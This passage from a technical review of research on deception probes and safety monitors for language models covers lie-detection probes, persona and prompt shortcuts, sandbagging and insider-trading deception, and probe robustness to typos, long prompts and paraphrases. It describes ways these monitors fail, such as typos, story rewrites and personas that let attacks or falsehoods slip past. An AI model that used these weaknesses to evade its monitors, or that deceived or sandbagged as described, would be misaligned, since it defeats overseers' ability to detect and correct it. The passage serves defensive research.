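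In these data, every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true answer follows the default prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. They then built three test sets in which truth runs against a possible shortcut:

- **Likelihood.** A game gives points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, the model considers a wrong answer far more likely than the right one.
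- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may disagree with Nora.
- **Compliance.** The prompt requires an answer in square brackets. Asked for 7 + 6, the model gives either (13), which is right but breaks the rule, or [11], which is wrong but follows it.

The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. Chance is again 0.5, and a score of 0 means that a probe ranks every false answer above every true one. The first row is von Klinski and colleagues' new probe, and the others are a selection of earlier ones.

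| Training data | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe: facts, some with contrary instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
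| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. Seven scored below chance on compliance, so more often than not they ranked wrong answers in the required brackets above right answers in the wrong brackets. The eighth, in the last row, passed that test but completely reversed the ranking on persona belief.

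The new probe is a logistic regression trained on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. A third of its training examples are plain statements, a third are negated statements, and a third are questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, one prompt tells the model always to answer no, then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labelled honest, although it breaks the instruction and the model gives it a probability below 1%. So neither obedience to the instruction nor the likelihood of the answer can explain all the labels.

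Compliance still agrees with truth in the other two thirds of the data, but this does no harm because truth alone predicts every label, so compliance adds no information. Color added information in the two-bit problem because the digit predicted the label correctly only 75% of the time.

Von Klinski and colleagues also measured what each change contributed. Their baseline probe, which read the last token of a plain statement, scored 0.628 on the persona data with separate prompts. Reading the marker at the end of the turn instead raised this to 0.900. Putting the statements into a chat made little difference, and adding the contrary instructions (with the chemical elements) raised the score to 0.980. Those instructions also raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000.

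The researchers point out that the perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove these shortcuts. The persona results are stronger evidence, since the training data contain no personas. A probe can pass all three tests and still fail with personas. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on each test but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt, so there must be other, unidentified shortcuts. The new probe also does worse with some personas than others. On Gemma 3 27B, it averaged 0.900 when both answers shared a persona prompt, but scored 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

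### Is a persona presentation or substance?

Whether a model lies when it plays a flat-earther and says the Earth is flat depends on the definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a response that contradicts what the model consistently states as the default assistant, because users read the same falsehood whatever led the model to produce it. Under this definition, the persona is part of the presentation, like wording or format, since changing it must not change whether the response counts as a lie.

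A more familiar definition requires an intention to deceive, so the persona can affect the label. A user who asks the model to play a flat-earther is not misled when it says the earth is flat, but the same sentence from the default assistant would be misleading. The two cases have the same label under the first definition and different labels under the second. No training method can determine which definition to use, and training on the wrong one would train a probe to ignore what its developer wants to detect.

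The definition also affects how to interpret a failure. The "Did you lie?" probe reads the activations as the model answers that question. A sincere flat-earther who called the Earth round would be lying, so a score far below 0.5 may partly reflect the model answering correctly in character. This doesn't fully explain the score, because the same probe ranked true answers above false ones when only Nora's private belief was at issue.

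The right definition depends on the monitor's purpose. A monitor that protects people from false medical advice should ignore the persona, since otherwise a user could disable it by asking the model to play a medieval physician. But a monitor for models deceiving their developers should take the persona into account, so that it doesn't flag every villain in a novel. Lopez-Paz's proposal to keep what answers share across personas treats the persona as presentation, so it would suit only the first purpose.

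Developers with both purposes may need two probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single universal deception probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception could improve it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit, because they chose the best probe for each type after seeing the results. They also found that the choice of instructions used to create honest and deceptive training examples explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. The definition of deception that those instructions imply may therefore matter more than how the probe is fitted.

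Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the default assistant answers correctly, so the model's usual belief always matches the facts, and the persona data can't show which of the two a probe tracks. The difference matters when a model is honestly mistaken, because only a probe that tracks belief would avoid calling the mistake a lie.

### A perfect score across topics

Testing a probe on a new topic seems a good way to rule out shortcuts. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained linear probes on true answers and lies from the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one topic separated lies from true answers on the other two with an AUROC of 1.000.

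However, every lie followed the same role-play template, an invitation to play a fiction game, while every true answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that a probe can get a perfect score on any topic by detecting the template.

IRM with the three topics as environments would not solve this problem, because the template predicts the label perfectly in every topic. Putting true and false answers after the same prompt, as in the persona experiment, would help.

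Nyoma then used a second template, a bluffing game in which the model tries to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one template and tested on the other had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within the same model family and 0.821 across families. The original signal therefore reflected more than the template's wording. But both templates ask for a falsehood, so a probe may be detecting that request rather than the lie.

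Prompt length is another possible shortcut, because the prompts for lies were longer. When Nyoma padded the other prompts to the same length, transfer between Qwen and another family, SmolLM2, stayed at 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means that the ranking reversed. Something other than lying must therefore have determined the ranking for Phi-3. Nyoma could not determine whether length or the padding itself caused the drop.

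### Finding the features that transfer

A probe may fail on a new kind of deception because the activations lack the necessary information or because the probe learned the wrong weights. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found evidence for the second explanation. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on two insider-trading scenarios and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly.

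The probes used the activations' 100 leading principal components, the directions in which the training activations vary most. Probes trained on the new scenarios scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so these components contained the necessary information. But a probe trained on role-play scored 0.706 on one insider-trading scenario, 0.874 on the other and 0.606 on sandbagging.

They then searched for a better subset of components. At each step, they added whichever component most improved a role-play-trained probe on the new scenario, and stopped when none helped. The search selected 8 to 15 components on average. The probe was still trained only on role-play, yet its AUROC rose to 0.929 on the first insider-trading scenario and 0.832 on sandbagging. Developers can't use this search against an unfamiliar kind of deception, because it needs labeled examples from the new scenario.

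To avoid needing such labels, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component. The model described the contrast and rated how well that contrast should generalize. The 19 components that received the top rating in two runs gave scores of 0.881 and 0.662. Compared with the search that used labels, this closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging.

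The method resembles last-layer retraining, since the features stay frozen, but it restricts which features the probe may use instead of balancing the data. That makes it attractive when developers can't list the shortcuts in advance. Choosing components by the size of their weights in the original probe did not help, because that probe relied most on the components that failed to transfer. The evidence is limited to one model and one source of training data.

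### Reading the activations after a typo

The methods discussed so far change what a probe learns from a given set of activations. Developers can also change where in the text the probe reads them. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) compared the two approaches in *Latent Undertow*, using ordinary typing errors. Their probe detects malicious prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activation at the last token of the user's message. They trained it on 168,440 examples from 29 datasets.

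On clean text, with a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 97.4% of malicious ones. An average of 3.3 small edits per message, such as a neighboring key typed by mistake or a missing period, reduced this to 85.4%. AUROC, an average measure, hardly reflected the drop, falling by only 0.0055.

They tried two remedies that keep the same kind of probe. The first retrains the probe on messages with random combinations of similar errors. The second appends a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the message, reads the activation at the end of that text, and then discards the text so that the language model's reply doesn't change. The table gives the percentage of malicious prompts caught.

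| Method | Clean text | Text with typos | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 97.4 | 85.4 | 12.0 |
| Training on text with typos | 97.5 | 93.8 | 3.7 |
| Reading after a fixed text | 99.3 | 98.7 | 0.6 |

#### Why the position matters

If typos move an activation from x to x + δ, a linear probe's score changes by

w · (x + δ) − w · x = w · δ

Training on text with typos can only adjust the probe's weights, w. They must keep w · δ small for every likely typo, where δ is the change the typo causes in the activations, and still separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. If a direction helps detect attacks but also changes with typos, the probe has to use it less and loses some of its information about attacks. Reading the activations later makes δ itself small, so the probe can keep using every informative direction.

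David and colleagues found that a typo leaves the length of an activation almost unchanged but rotates it. A rotation by an angle θ moves an activation of length R by

‖δ‖ = 2R · sin(θ/2)

Changing "France" to "Crance" at the end of a short question rotated the activation at the reading position by 44.2°, a distance of 0.75R. A wrong-key typo ten tokens before the reading position rotated it by 4.7° on average, a distance of 0.08R, so the largest possible change in the probe's score is about nine times smaller for the earlier typo.

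The effect fades because later tokens also draw on the rest of the message, which has not changed. The language model therefore corrects most of the effect before the probe reads anything. The fixed text also means the probe always reads the same token, which may explain why it does better on clean text too. A more flexible classifier at the original position lost 12.5 points, so the problem was the position rather than the probe's simplicity.

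#### What a later reading does not fix

This explanation applies to errors close to the reading position. When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, the original probe lost 6.9 points. A nonlinear probe that averages over the whole message lost 16.8 points, compared with only 0.3 for the smaller edits near the end. Probes that give more weight to some tokens, or use only the highest-scoring ones, lost about 4 points. Typos this frequent also change more than presentation, because they sometimes led the language model to comply with harmful requests it had refused in clean text.

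New kinds of data caused far larger losses than typos did. When the researchers held out a whole dataset, the original probe caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts on clean text at the same false-positive rate. Reading after the fixed text raised this to 47.2%.

### A short attack in a very long prompt

Google DeepMind's production probes had a similar problem with length. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, in which a harmful request appeared before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If a probe averages its scores over all tokens, a 100-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only 1/9,000 of the tokens in that average.

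Taking the highest token score instead solves this problem but creates another. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, and the tokens were independent, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would raise a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 0.59

The table compares several designs on this tradeoff, with all figures given as percentages. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The rolling version computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

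| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long prompts | Attacks in stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 43.4 |
| Attention, highest scores at test time | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 3.9 |
| Attention, rolling windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 35.5 |

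The rolling probe was trained without long prompts but performed almost as well as the attention probe trained on them. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, because their activations do not fit into the processors' memory. As with typos, changing how the probe reads the text gave most of the benefit that more training data would have given. The probe's design also affected the error more than the random seed did. Choosing the best of 100 seeds on validation data typically reduced the test error by 0.003, while the best design had an error 0.039 lower than the simplest one.

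But the rolling probe missed 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Rewriting an attack as a story changes the harmful passage itself, whereas a longer input only surrounds the passage with other text, so a probe can still detect it by processing it separately. No design was best on every shift, and Kramár and colleagues recommend combining a suitable design with varied training data.

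### Direct trials of invariance training

Few studies have tried IRM, Group DRO or adversarial training on probes or text monitors. One was the SIFT study, in which averaging several seeds helped more than the invariance penalties did.

#### IRM on a frozen language model

The most favorable results for IRM come from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. Its classifier is effectively a probe, because it is one linear layer on the averaged activations of DistilBERT, a small frozen language model. The paper tests nine combinations of dataset and shortcut in which the shortcut reversed after training. IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM on familiar data.

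A less artificial experiment used biographies, where gender predicts profession. The stereotype held for 99% of people in one training environment and 80% in the other, and was reversed in the test. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRMv1.

These gains are much larger than those Dranker and colleagues found when they trained all of BERT. One likely reason is that the nine combinations had at least 35,000 examples per environment, too many for a linear layer with 768 weights to memorize. A probe trained on a few hundred examples could make the penalty small by memorizing them, but this layer couldn't. The experiments include no comparison with balanced data.

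A shortcut that carries some meaning was harder to remove. The researchers inserted one actor's name mostly into positive film reviews and another's mostly into negative ones. With ERM, a misleading name reduced accuracy by 18.6 points. IRMv1 with λ = 100 cut this drop to 4.9 points, but overall test accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. With λ = 10, overall accuracy was 74.5%, but misleading names still reduced accuracy by 14.6 points.

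#### Group DRO on a safety filter

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested Group DRO on a filter that blocks unsafe prompts for image generators. The existing filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard American English and 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English. Random typos that changed the text's numerical representation by the same amount did not reproduce the dialect effect, so unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain it.

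Kim and colleagues retrained the filter with 12 groups, one for each combination of six varieties of English and two labels. Group DRO, which draws equal numbers of examples from each group and minimizes the worst group's error, reduced the disparity. Most of the improvement remained when they kept the equal sampling but minimized the average error instead. Balanced sampling therefore explains most of the gain, just as resampling explained the gains of CORAL and IRM on CivilComments.

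#### Training a monitor to ignore paraphrases

Guard models judge whether a language model's responses are safe. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) trained such models to give paraphrases the same score. Before this training, one guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41.

The result depended on which score the guard models were trained to give all paraphrases in a set. Training toward the average of the paraphrases' scores often gave the fewest changed verdicts, but it did so by pushing scores toward "safe", and accuracy on a separate safety benchmark fell. This is a mild form of the failure in which a model gives every input the same score, which is stable but useless. A target that usually leans toward the less safe scores reduced the average rate of changed verdicts from 36% to 15%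 across six guard models, and accuracy rose for five of them.

Pinneri and Louizos also report that the improvement extends to styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk, but their figures are mixed. The larger Granite Guardian and Llama Guard models both improved on responses they had confidently rated unsafe, but got worse on those they had confidently rated safe. A paraphrase in a new style changed the Granite Guardian model's verdict on 18.9% of these safe-rated responses before training and 26.9% after. For the Llama Guard model, the share rose from 6.5% to 10.0%.

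#### An experiment that IRM might not win

Nobody has compared IRM with balanced data on the lie-detection probes, but existing results suggest that IRM would add little when the shortcut is known. In the training data of von Klinski and colleagues, compliance agrees with truth in two of the three kinds of example and opposes it in the third. IRM needs this variation to reject compliance, but ordinary logistic regression on the pooled data already scored 1.000 on the compliance test for Llama, so IRM could not have improved that score. IRM could still help with a shortcut that nobody has named, if the shortcut's relation to truth happened to vary between the environments.
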